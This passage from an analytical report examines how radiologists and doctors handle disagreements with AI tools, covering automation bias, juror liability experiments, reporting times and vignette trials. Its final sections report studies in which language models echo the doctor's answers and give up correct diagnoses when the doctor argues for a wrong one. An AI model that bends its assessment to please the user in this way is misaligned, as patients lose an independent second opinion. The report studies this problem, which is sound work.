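A count of corrected reports does not show how many patients were better off. Some missed findings need urgent treatment, but others change nothing because the patient is already taking the right drug. Aidoc summarises a study of 2,349 scans for suspected embolism and 4,609 other CT scans, in which several patients with clots that only the AI had detected were already taking anticoagulants. Cross-Check recorded whether and how fast staff corrected the report, which is a reasonable measure of the process. Estimating the harm averted would also require checking whether each correction changed the treatment and what probably would have happened without it.

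Outcome studies of AI in embolism care have not been encouraging so far. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports on 484 emergency patients with serious embolisms and finds that outcomes were no better after the hospital introduced AI alerts than before. This result is only loosely relevant to rechecking, because the alerts came before the radiologist's reading and every patient in the study had a diagnosed embolism, so it could not show the benefit of finding a missed one.

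LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of AI for chest X-rays, went further than most by looking at what happened after people overruled the AI. Experts reviewed 26,505 disagreements, 94% of the total. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports that some patients were diagnosed with cancer after a reader had dismissed the AI's finding, but that the investigators know of only a few definite reader errors. As with the overruled cancers in AIMS, the AI may have been right about the patient without giving the reader enough reason to act.

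It is harder still to establish whether reading improves over the years. The study of incidental embolisms compared the last four months of 2022, before the AI was in use, with the same months of 2023. Radiologists reported embolisms in 0.35% of scans in the first period and 0.63% in the second. This is encouraging, but it rests on only about 50 embolisms in total, and the increase was in clots in the segmental arteries, the smaller branches. GEMINI showed how far detection can drift between two periods without AI.

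First Read's lower discrepancy rate comes from comparing reports written with and without the software, so it does not show a department improving over time either. It could also be affected by one set of scans being harder to read than the other. Other programmes monitor the AI itself. Aidoc's *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring* describes a language model that tracked an embolism detector over 11,999 scans, with human oversight. Mosaic tracks how often radiologists keep or change the AI's draft findings, partly to detect over-reliance. Neither measure is enough alone, because a falling disagreement rate, such as researchers have tracked for pulmonary embolism over several years, can mean that radiologists are reading scans better or that they are deferring to the AI more. To find out which, a hospital should give the same kind of blinded review to a random sample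 of reports every year.

### The disagreement as evidence in court

Every procedure described here leaves a record that the AI flagged something the radiologist did not report. Departments may keep such a record even if they don't recheck reports. According to *Radiologist burnout*, a review of the pressures on the profession, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. If the patient later sues, a lawyer could show a jury the AI's mark beside the negative report.

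In an experiment published in March 2026, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might react (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Online, 282 adults read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. Doctors ordered a CT to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that can make a brain bleed worse. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

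The investigators randomly varied how the radiologist had read the scan. In one version, the radiologist read it once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then read it again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Among participants given the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) given the two-reading version.

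The difference is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33 calculated from these counts. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side against a radiologist who read the scan only once, but the increase calculated from the counts is 41%. Both figures are large, given that the patient's injury and the radiologist's error were identical. This effect gives departments a legal reason to follow the Royal College of Radiologists' draft advice to form an impression before opening the AI output.

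The experiment does not show that reading twice protects a radiologist in a real trial, because participants judged a short written scenario without the witnesses and competing experts a jury would hear. It also did not test the situation Cross-Check was designed for, in which the radiologist never opened the AI's result. Jurors might see that as an innocent oversight, or as worse than considering the flag and rejecting it. Reading twice also takes longer, and Bernstein accepts in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice will have to weigh the extra time against the legal benefit.

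The team's earlier experiment used the same brain bleed. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 72.9% of participants sided against the radiologist when the AI had found the bleed, and 50.0% did when the AI had also missed it. Grayson Baird, one of the investigators, says in Penn State's account that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing and being wrong will count against them. Patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. The disagreement rate would also become misleading, because it would fall while false alarms rose.

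Radiologists raised a similar worry at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, where speakers discussed how to collect disagreements with AI. One project discussed there would let radiologists reject AI findings within the hospital's image archive. Some in the audience asked whether a recorded disagreement could be used against them, according to Carey, in *ECR*. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and consultant on AI regulation, replied that trends matter more than single cases. He said the AI has a problem if everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with it, but the problem may be the radiologist if only one person does.

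That answer is sensible as quality control, but it is unlikely to reassure the one radiologist whose disagreement rate stands out. That radiologist may be careless, or may be the only person in the department who still checks the AI properly, and a manager cannot tell which from the disagreement rate alone. Sergey Morozov, another speaker, insisted that somebody must check what radiologists reject, a step that protects the careful outlier as well as the patient.

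A good log might even help the defence. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the earlier experiment, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Bernstein says that knowing the AI's error rate also made people more sympathetic to a radiologist who wrongly disagreed with it. At Northwell, experts found that 85.6% of the embolism flags that radiologists had rejected were false alarms. A hospital can show a jury such a figure only if it has recorded its disagreements and had someone settle them.

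## Disagreement and reporting time after AI adoption: two hospital studies

Formal rechecks of disputed reports are still unusual. Many hospitals add AI to ordinary reporting, and researchers later compare how often doctors disagreed and how long reports took before and after the change. Two large studies made this comparison, one of lung CT in Beijing and one of pulmonary embolism in an American health system. Neither had an independent reference standard, so their disagreement rates and claims about time need careful reading.

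### Five kinds of delay

"Delay" can mean at least five different intervals. The shortest is usually the time from the scan to the AI's result. The time from the scan to the signed report is much longer, and the radiologist spends only a small part of it drafting. If two assessments differ, settling the disagreement also takes time. Patients care most about the time to diagnosis or treatment, which depends on scanners, appointments and staff as well as on the report.

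In the silent test at two London breast screening services, Kelly and colleagues measured a median of 17.7 minutes from screening to the AI's reading and 2.08 days to the first human reading. No woman got her result sooner, because the AI's readings played no part in her care. In live use, the AI could save only the wait for the second reader, since a woman would still wait for the first human reader, and for arbitration if that reader and the AI disagreed.

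Some comparisons start timing the AI and the radiologist at different points. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports a median of 10.6 seconds for the AI and 3.3 hours for the radiologist's report, across 19,641 chest X-rays. The AI figure is the software's processing time, while the radiologist figure includes time the X-ray waited unread overnight or in a backlog.

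The LungIMPACT chest X-ray trial followed the later intervals too. Both groups had the AI, but only on randomly chosen days did it move suspicious X-rays to the front of the reporting queue. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* gives these medians for 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors and other primary care staff:

| Interval from the X-ray | No prioritisation | AI prioritisation |
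|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. The 13 hours saved on the report are about 1% of the time to diagnosis, and they were lost while patients waited for a CT. In an earlier study by members of the same team, a radiographer read the X-ray immediately and sent the patient for a same-day CT, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32 without AI. In LungIMPACT, the hospitals reported X-rays faster but had no free CT capacity, and only 172 patients had a same-day CT.

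The trial also shows how long diagnosis took when the AI and the radiologist disagreed. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer:

| Radiologist's report | AI result | Patients | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

Promptly reviewing the X-rays that only the AI flagged might have brought forward some of the 53 diagnoses in the third row, perhaps by two months each. The figure of 53 is an upper limit because an AI result counted as "abnormal" if the AI flagged anything on the X-ray, whether or not it was the tumour. The 33 patients in the last row waited longest, and a review of disagreements would not have included them.

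### Lung nodules in two Beijing hospitals

At Beijing Anzhen Hospital and Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, a junior radiologist drafts each CT report and a senior radiologist corrects and releases it. In January 2019, Anzhen introduced software that marks and measures lung nodules, and Changgung did the same in June 2021. Both junior and senior radiologists can see the software's results.

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy of Lung Nodules in Chest Computed Tomography*, compared juniors' drafts with seniors' final reports for 12,889 patients scanned between April 2018 and March 2022, treating the seniors' version as correct. After AI adoption, the share of reports that seniors changed rose from 4.73% to 7.23% at Anzhen and from 6.67% to 7.77% at Changgung, though the Changgung increase could be due to chance. If AI had made the juniors more accurate, the share should have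 fallen.

Seniors can change a draft by adding a nodule that the junior missed or by removing one that they don't believe in. The published error rates make it possible to work out how many changes were of each kind:

| Per 1,000 patients | Reports changed | Nodule added | Nodule removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, before AI | 47 | 33 | 14 |
| Anzhen, first year | 72 | 39 | 34 |
| Anzhen, second year | 84 | 24 | 60 |
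| Anzhen, third year | 61 | 23 | 38 |
| Changgung, before AI | 67 | 51 | 16 |
| Changgung, after AI | 78 | 60 | 17 |

At Anzhen, juniors with AI eventually missed fewer nodules, but they also reported many more nodules that seniors then deleted. By the second year, deletions had quadrupled. Liu and colleagues suggest that the software marked blood vessels and image artefacts as nodules, and that radiologists disagree about whether very small spots are worth reporting. Changgung had no such surge in deletions, and its seniors mostly added nodules to reports, as they had before.

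Seniors were probably not editing more heavily overall, since their changes to other lung findings, which the software did not mark, stayed at about 4% of reports at Anzhen and 6% at Changgung. However, the analysis did not adjust for changes in the patient mix. At Anzhen the share of hospital inpatients fell from 34% to 15%, and at Changgung the share of patients from the emergency room rose from 18% to 43%.

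The share of final reports that listed a nodule also rose, from 39% to 55% at Anzhen and from 46% to 53% at Changgung. This change matters more to patients. Some of the additional nodules may have been early cancers, while others would have led only to worry and repeat scans. Nobody can say how many were of each kind without biopsies or follow-up.

### When both doctors see the same AI output

Seniors at Anzhen changed fewer reports in the third year than in the second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as improving accuracy, but they define accuracy as the share of drafts whose statements about nodules the senior left unchanged. Fewer changes therefore mean higher "accuracy" by definition, whether or not the reports got better.

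A senior doctor can make fewer changes to a junior's reports even as more nodules are missed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 patients each have a nodule. Without AI, the junior misses ten and the senior restores seven, so there are seven changes and three nodules stay missed. If both doctors then come to rely on software that misses eight of the 100, the senior sees nothing to correct, so changes fall to zero and eight nodules stay missed.

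Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the AI may have influenced the seniors' revisions. But juniors and seniors may instead have learned over three years which of the software's marks to ignore, in which case the reports did improve. A blinded review of a sample of scans from each year would show which happened. Follow-up scans would also help, since a vessel that the software mistook for a nodule will still look like a vessel a year later.

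### Drafting time at the same hospitals

*Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography*, a second paper by largely the same team (Liu, Wu and colleagues), measured how long juniors took to write 185,044 drafts, from when the images loaded until the junior pressed "Submit". The team used CT scans of other parts of the body as a comparison, since the nodule software could not affect those. The same 74 radiologists wrote reports throughout.

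| Adjusted minutes per draft | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest CT | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Anzhen, other CT | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest CT | 6.09 | 7.18 | no data |
| Changgung, other CT | 7.70 | 7.90 | no data |

By the second year, chest drafts at Anzhen took 28% less time than before, while other drafts took about as long as before. Relative to the comparison scans, chest drafts became 2.66 minutes faster (95% confidence interval 1.96 to 3.35). At Changgung, they became about 0.9 minutes slower relative to the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suspect that Anzhen's more experienced staff adapted faster. Changgung had also used its software for less than a year when the data ended, so it may have caught up later.

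The paper's headline result, which pools the two hospitals, is that AI slowed drafting by 0.86 minutes. This figure is probably misleading, since a simple weighted average of the hospitals' separate results would show a small time saving. Most chest scans before AI came from Changgung, where juniors drafted reports in about six minutes, while most of those after AI came from Anzhen, where drafting had always taken longer. The pooled analysis seems to have counted part of this difference between hospitals as an effect of AI.

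A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day could realistically save about an hour, which is a large saving. Liu and colleagues estimate two hours for a radiologist who reads more than 50, but that would be true only if every scan were a chest CT. At Anzhen, chest scans made up about 46% of the scans in the study after the AI arrived.

Some of that hour's work might have shifted to the seniors, whose time the study did not measure. The extra corrections would account for little of it. Anzhen's seniors changed about 25 more reports per 1,000 patients after AI adoption than before, which would add only about eight seconds per scan even if each change took five minutes. Checking the AI's marks on every scan could take longer.

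The drafting paper is wrong to say that the earlier study found stable accuracy after senior review, because that study treated the senior's report as the truth and so could not measure its accuracy. The second year also had the most deletions in the earlier study's data. Juniors may have drafted quickly that year partly because they copied the software's findings and left someone else to sort them. This is only a suspicion, since neither paper links speed to corrections in individual reports, but the hospitals could check it from their own records.

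### Pulmonary embolism in one health system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism at eight sites of an American academic health system. The reports were signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. The sites introduced AI software one after another from August 2019 to July 2022. If the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and shows an orange alert with the suspicious area marked. When the radiologist and the AI disagreed, the radiologist's decision stood without a second review.

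On average, radiologists accepted 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Most of this gap follows from embolism being uncommon, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists trust the AI more readily when it finds nothing. Among the 53,880 scans with an AI result, the AI alone reported a clot in about 940 and the radiologist alone in about 850. Those 940 scans are a much larger share of the roughly 5,700 positive results than the 850 are of the roughly 48,000 negative ones.

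In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then levelled off.

### Learning or automation bias

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall from 30% to 12%. Radiologists may have seen how flagged cases turned out and learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its output properly, which would be automation bias. The fall fits both explanations equally well.

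A radiologist might reject 30 of 100 positive AI results in the first year and 12 of 100 later. If 12 in every 100 are wrong, the radiologist at first dismissed at least 18 real clots and may later have learned to reject only the wrong results. If 30 in every 100 are wrong, the radiologist may have been right every time in the first year, and later reported at least 18 clots that don't exist. The study has no reference standard for the flagged scans, so its rejection rates can't be used to determine whether accuracy improved.

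Experiments show that automation bias can be strong. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had built up the readers' trust with ten correct suggestions and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have. In another experiment, ten NHS readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers without AI, but 39% with an AI that missed those cancers. Deference is therefore plausible in the embolism study, though neither experiment measured how common it is in daily work.

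On average, radiologists overruled the AI's negative results in 2% to 3% of cases throughout. This is weak evidence against simple deference. If radiologists had been giving in to the AI generally, they should also have reported fewer of the clots it missed, but they might have given in to its bright orange alerts and still read unflagged scans as carefully as before.

A third possible explanation is that the AI raised fewer false alarms in later years, perhaps because the patients or the scans had changed. Radiologists may then have rejected fewer flags without changing their own behaviour. The overall diagnosis rate hints at this. If the AI had flagged the same share of scans every year, a fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would have added nearly two embolism diagnoses per 100 scans, on top of the usual ten. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues see no visible change in the monthly rate, but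 it ranges from 7% to 14%, so a rise could go unnoticed.

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Part of this variation is noise, because the quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read a median of only seven each, and the AI would typically flag at most one of those seven.

The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with positive results most often (91%). Agreement was about 81% both for radiologists who rarely did so (8% of alerts) and for those who often did (45%). Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group ignored the AI while the 45% group examined it critically. If so, radiologists can disagree with the AI equally often for opposite reasons.

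Repeat scans provide little evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days, and the percentages imply that 26 of them had an AI flag that the radiologist had rejected. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI both reported an embolism in eight of the 26 and both reported none in 17. The eight may have had a clot that the radiologist missed the first time, or a new one. When only the radiologist had reported an embolism on the first scan, both called 54% of the repeat scans negative. The first diagnosis could still have been right, because clots can dissolve. Even when both had reported an embolism the first time, both did so again in only 36% of repeat scans.

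The same kind of yearly blinded review could distinguish learning from automation bias if it included flags the radiologist accepted. Radiologists who had learned would reject fewer flags of real clots in later years and just as many false flags, whereas if automation bias had set in, more of the accepted flags would be false. A hospital could also hide the AI's result on a small random share of scans until the radiologist has committed to an answer, then show it before the report goes out. If these first answers got worse over the years, the radiologists would have become dependent on the software.

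### Time and deaths in the embolism study

The average time from ordering the scan to diagnosis rose slightly, from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, or nine minutes. For patients with an embolism, whom the AI was supposed to move to the front of the queue, it rose by 23 minutes, from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues attribute this to longer review of flagged scans. Longer review may explain part of the increase, but the interval also includes the wait for the scanner.

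The AI had little chance to speed up reporting by moving scans up the queue, because radiologists had usually opened them before its alerts arrived. For the typical radiologist, this was true of 99.7% of alerts. In the London screening services, by contrast, the AI finished two days before the first human reader.

Keeping reporting time steady may still have been an achievement, because the average number of these scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. Total scans were 16% higher in the period after AI adoption than in the period before, even though the later period was much shorter, so the yearly workload grew by far more than 16%. It is unclear whether AI helped the department cope, because staffing and patients also changed. For example, the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

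Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. That is fair for deaths within a year, which went from 11.7% to 11.8%, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, more than chance would readily explain. The rise is not good evidence that the AI did harm, because the later period included the pandemic and more emergency patients, and the comparison does not adjust for either. The mortality figures are also not good evidence that the AI was safe, since about nine in ten of these patients had no embolism, and even a large effect on those who did would barely change the overall death rate.

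### Stroke alerts

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides earlier evidence, from a randomised stroke trial, that AI can shorten the time to treatment itself. Some strokes are caused by a clot blocking a large artery in the brain. Doctors can often pull the clot out through a catheter, a procedure called thrombectomy, which works better the sooner it starts.

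Four hospitals in the Houston area took part in the trial in 2021 and early 2022. It had a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital starts without the new system and each switches it on at a different preset date. Investigators can then separate the system's effect from general improvement by comparing hospitals with and without it during the same months. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last because it had more trainees to prepare.

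The software analysed each scan in under five minutes on average and alerted the whole stroke team through a phone app, where they could also view the images and message one another. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the system cut the time from arrival to the start of the procedure by 11.2 minutes, from a median of 100 minutes before it was introduced. When Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues adjusted for the passage of time, the estimate was 11.3 minutes.

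The trial tested the alerts, the shared images and the messaging as one package, so a hospital might save some of the 11 minutes with group messaging alone. It also included only patients who had the procedure, so the result does not reflect the effects of false alarms or show what happened to patients whose blocked artery the AI missed.

Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, but this was an unadjusted comparison of 44 deaths with 13, and saving 11 minutes is unlikely to explain so large a drop. The proportion of patients who regained their independence did not differ. Sánchez notes that the trial was large enough to test treatment times but too small to test recovery.

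A newer but weaker study, *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), also reports a time saving. It compared 84 patients treated before one hospital adopted the same company's software with 138 treated afterwards, and the time from arrival to the procedure was shorter in the later group. The hospital adopted the software in July 2020, during the pandemic, and one author works for the company.

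The contrast with LungIMPACT probably has more to do with the hospitals than with the AI. A stroke alert reaches the people who carry out the next step, and they can begin at once. Moving a chest X-ray to the top of the queue gets it reported sooner, but the patient then waits weeks for a CT.

### Settling disagreements faster

None of these studies measured how long it takes to settle a disagreement. An imaging group at an American cancer centre measured this for disagreements between people. The group reviews scans for the centre's cancer trials, and quality checkers and the doctors running the trials can dispute its findings. Before 2023, disputes went back and forth between doctors and quality staff, with periodic reviews.

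In January 2023 the group created a dedicated consult shift. A dashboard lists every open disagreement, an imaging specialist watches it, and a radiologist on call for the purpose settles new cases as they arrive. Virarkar, Supsupin and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a dedicated consult shift on reducing time to resolution*, compared about 1,245 disagreements from before and after the change:

| Time to settle a disagreement | 2017–2022 | 2023–2025 |
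|---|---|---|
| Median | 20.9 days | 5.0 days |
| Mean | 100.6 days | 33.0 days |
| Longest | 577 days | 323 days |

The reported improvement is large but probably overstated. Virarkar and colleagues counted only disagreements settled by May 2025, when the data ended. A disagreement from March 2025 could be included only if it was settled within about three months, so slow recent cases are missing. Staffing and the mix of trials may also have changed, and nobody checked whether the faster decisions were as accurate as the slower ones.

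Even so, the idea would suit a hospital that reviews disagreements with AI. Software can flag a disagreement within minutes of a scan, but the disagreement can go unresolved for weeks if no one is assigned to settle it. A five-day median would still be far too slow for a suspected embolism, so the hospital would need someone on duty, including nights and weekends, who can review those scans the same day.

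## Comparing the doctor's and the AI's diagnoses side by side: vignette trials

A disagreement about a scan can go unresolved for days. If the AI is a language model, the doctor can read its opinion and resolve the disagreement within minutes. Researchers have mostly tested ways of organising that exchange on vignettes, which are written patient descriptions that already include the history, examination and test results.

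*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to a structured discrepancy review. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, the AI set out both assessments in a table and criticised them, and the doctor decided. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4 with a long set of standing instructions. Seventy American doctors, 39 of them still in training, completed 254 cases in the winter of 2024–25. They joined online sessions in small groups, and the investigators randomly assigned each session either to see the AI's assessment first (27 doctors) or to give their own answers first (43 doctors).

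### One case in both orders

One of the six vignettes describes a 76-year-old man with severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walks. The pain began a few days after doctors widened a coronary artery with a balloon and gave him the blood thinner heparin. He feels feverish and tired, is newly anaemic, and has a buildup in his blood of waste that the kidneys normally remove. The correct diagnosis is cholesterol embolism, in which fragments of cholesterol break off an artery wall and block smaller vessels downstream.

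Under the doctor-first order, the doctor reads the case, looks things up in the usual references, and fills in a form. It asks for three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The doctor then pastes the case and these answers into the chat. The standing instructions tell the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers, and to list five diagnoses and seven next steps. It then produces the comparison. For this patient, part of it might look like this (the entries are invented):

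| Diagnosis | Proposed by | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed leg arteries | Doctor and AI | Heart disease, pain on walking | Sudden onset, does not explain the kidney results |
| Internal bleeding from heparin | Doctor | Anaemia, back pain | Does not explain calf pain on walking |
| Cholesterol embolism | AI | Began days after the artery procedure, kidney results | Uncommon complication |

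The doctor can question any entry and must then revise or keep the original answers. Nobody else reviews the disagreement, so the same doctor also makes the final diagnosis.

In the AI-first group, the doctor pasted in the case straight away, read the AI's diagnoses and next steps, asked questions if necessary, and filled in the form once. The comparison table was optional in this group but was supposed to appear every time in the doctor-first group, so the groups differed in more than order. The AI left the table out in 10% of doctor-first cases.

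The AI also made factual mistakes. In one case, it said the patient had a fever, although his temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C). It acknowledged the mistake as soon as the doctor pointed it out.

### What the doctors scored

Two doctors who did not know where the answers came from marked each form out of 19. The vignettes and the marking scheme came from an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Three points are for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the evidence for and against them, two for the final diagnosis and two for the next steps. The trial's abstract calls the score diagnostic accuracy, but a score of 85% means that doctors earned 85% of these points, not that they diagnosed 85% of the patients correctly.

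| | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% | |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |

For the AI alone, the paper reports a score of 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. All three are higher than the score of either group of doctors who used the AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI's score is based on only 30 answers, five for each vignette. Nobody had told the AI to rank its next steps, so the markers had to count the first three as its best three.

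Everett and colleagues report a separate score for the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, which they call clinically actionable. In the doctor-first group, this score rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's answer, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, but the group had 146 cases.) The number of cases with all four points rose from 61 to 88. The published changes add up to a net gain of about 0.6 points per case, nearly half of the total gain, though these decisions carry only four of the 19 points.

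In the 12 cases where the score fell, the doctor would have done better to ignore the AI. Eleven of these cases lost one point. A lost point might mean a less specific diagnosis or a wrong test, and the trial did not assess how much harm either would do.

### The missing control group

The 75% score for conventional resources comes from the doctor-first group's first answers, so the rise from 75% to 82% is the change in the same doctors' scores after they saw the AI's opinion. Some of them might have improved their answers just by looking again, especially since most of the points are for listing evidence. To measure that, the trial would have needed a group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without AI.

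Some evidence suggests that a second look alone would have achieved little. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students who filled in a table to help them weigh the evidence were no more accurate than students who wrote down the first diagnosis that came to mind. But the participants were students, and the study scored only their diagnoses. In Everett and colleagues' trial, eight cases went from zero to four out of four on actionable decisions. Rereading a case is unlikely to change a doctor's mind so completely, so the AI probably caused most of those improvements.

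The AI-first result largely avoids this problem because doctors in that group answered only once, with AI, and their answers are compared with the doctor-first group's first answers, given without AI. The 9.9-point gain is therefore better evidence that the AI helped than the 6.8-point gain. It may still be too high if the doctor-first group put less effort into their first answers because they knew they could revise them. But their score of 75% on those answers is close to the median of 74% in the 2024 trial, where doctors without AI had no later chance to revise, so any reduction in effort was probably small.

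None of this shows that comparing the two opinions caused the improvement. The group for whom the comparison table was optional did at least as well as the group that was supposed to get it every time, so perhaps the doctors needed only a good list of diagnoses.

### Structured use against ordinary chat

In the 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 25 doctors access to GPT-4 through the ordinary ChatGPT interface and let them use it however they liked. Another 25 had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to the doctors' scores. The median was 76% with it and 74% without it, with an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% when the investigators gave it each case with a carefully written prompt.

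Everett and colleagues tried to fix this, and they attribute the larger gains in their trial to tailoring the AI for collaboration. They point out that both trials used the same vignettes and the AI did about equally well on its own in each, so a better model is unlikely to be the reason. Their explanation is plausible because every doctor in the later trial had to give the AI the whole case, and its reply covered everything the form required, including evidence for and against each diagnosis. Doctors in the earlier trial had to think to ask for that.

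But the comparison is between two trials run about a year apart, with different doctors and graders. In the later trial, 39% of the doctors already used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier one. Regular users may benefit more from it. In the 2024 trial, doctors who used such tools more than monthly gained 5 points from access and the others gained nothing, though both estimates are very uncertain.

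Chance could also explain part of the difference. Judging from the published confidence intervals, a gain of 6.8 points is not clearly larger than one of 2 points, and a gain of 9.9 points is only just distinguishable from one of 2 points. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to ordinary chat or the structured version would settle the question.

### When the AI copies the doctor

The two opinions can check each other only if they are independent. In the doctor-first group, the AI received the doctor's answers in the same message as the case. A language model computes its reply from the whole message, so telling it to ignore one part does not remove that part's influence.

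The team member who ran the sessions noticed that the AI's supposedly independent lists often resembled the doctor's. Everett and colleagues therefore compared the doctors' answers from 29 completed cases with two sets of AI lists for the same vignettes. When the AI had seen the doctor's answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases. In the lists from the AI-first group, where the AI had seen only the vignette, the figure was 3%. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covers only two of the six vignettes, but the difference in diagnoses is far too large to be due to chance.

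Agreement between a doctor and an AI is less informative if the AI copies some of the doctor's diagnoses. Suppose a doctor's main diagnosis is right in 70% of cases, and an AI working independently lists that diagnosis in 90% of the cases where it is right and 20% of the cases where it is wrong. If the diagnosis is on the AI's list, the chance that it is right rises from 70% to 91%. Now suppose the AI copies half of the doctor's diagnoses that it would otherwise have left out. It then lists 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones, so a match raises the chance to only 79%. The AI also leaves out only 40% of the doctor's wrong diagnoses, down from 80%, so half of the useful disagreements never appear in the table.

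Something similar seems to happen in English breast screening, where second readers disagree with the first reader less often when they can see the first reader's decision. Screening software can hide that decision, but the doctor in the vignette trial could not tell which diagnoses the AI would have reached on its own.

Several of the same researchers followed up in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They reused doctors' answers from the trial and ran each case 20 times through GPT-4o, a later version of the model. The AI's list shared at least three diagnoses with the doctor's in 79.4% of runs when the AI was given the doctor's answers, compared with 8.3% when it wasn't.

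The investigators then tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. When the doctor's list contained the correct diagnosis, the AI's list included it more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of that increase must come from the AI copying the doctor's list. When the investigators removed the correct diagnosis from the doctor's list and added poor next steps, the AI found it less often than when it worked alone, by an average of 5.4 points. This result is more worrying, because a second opinion is most useful when the doctor has missed the correct diagnosis.

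The size of this loss depends on the model. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning (extra computation before it answers), but only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. The 48% overlap in the trial may therefore overstate how much a newer model would copy. Newer models still sometimes repeated dangerous suggestions, however. Clinicians had rated some of the poor next steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9% of those at least once in 20 runs, compared with 77.8% for GPT-4o.

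Lopez and colleagues also tested what happens when a doctor argues with the AI about the diagnosis, as the trial's protocol allows:

| | AI was wrong and changed to the right diagnosis when the doctor argued for it | AI was right and gave up its diagnosis when the doctor argued for a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 26% | 6% |

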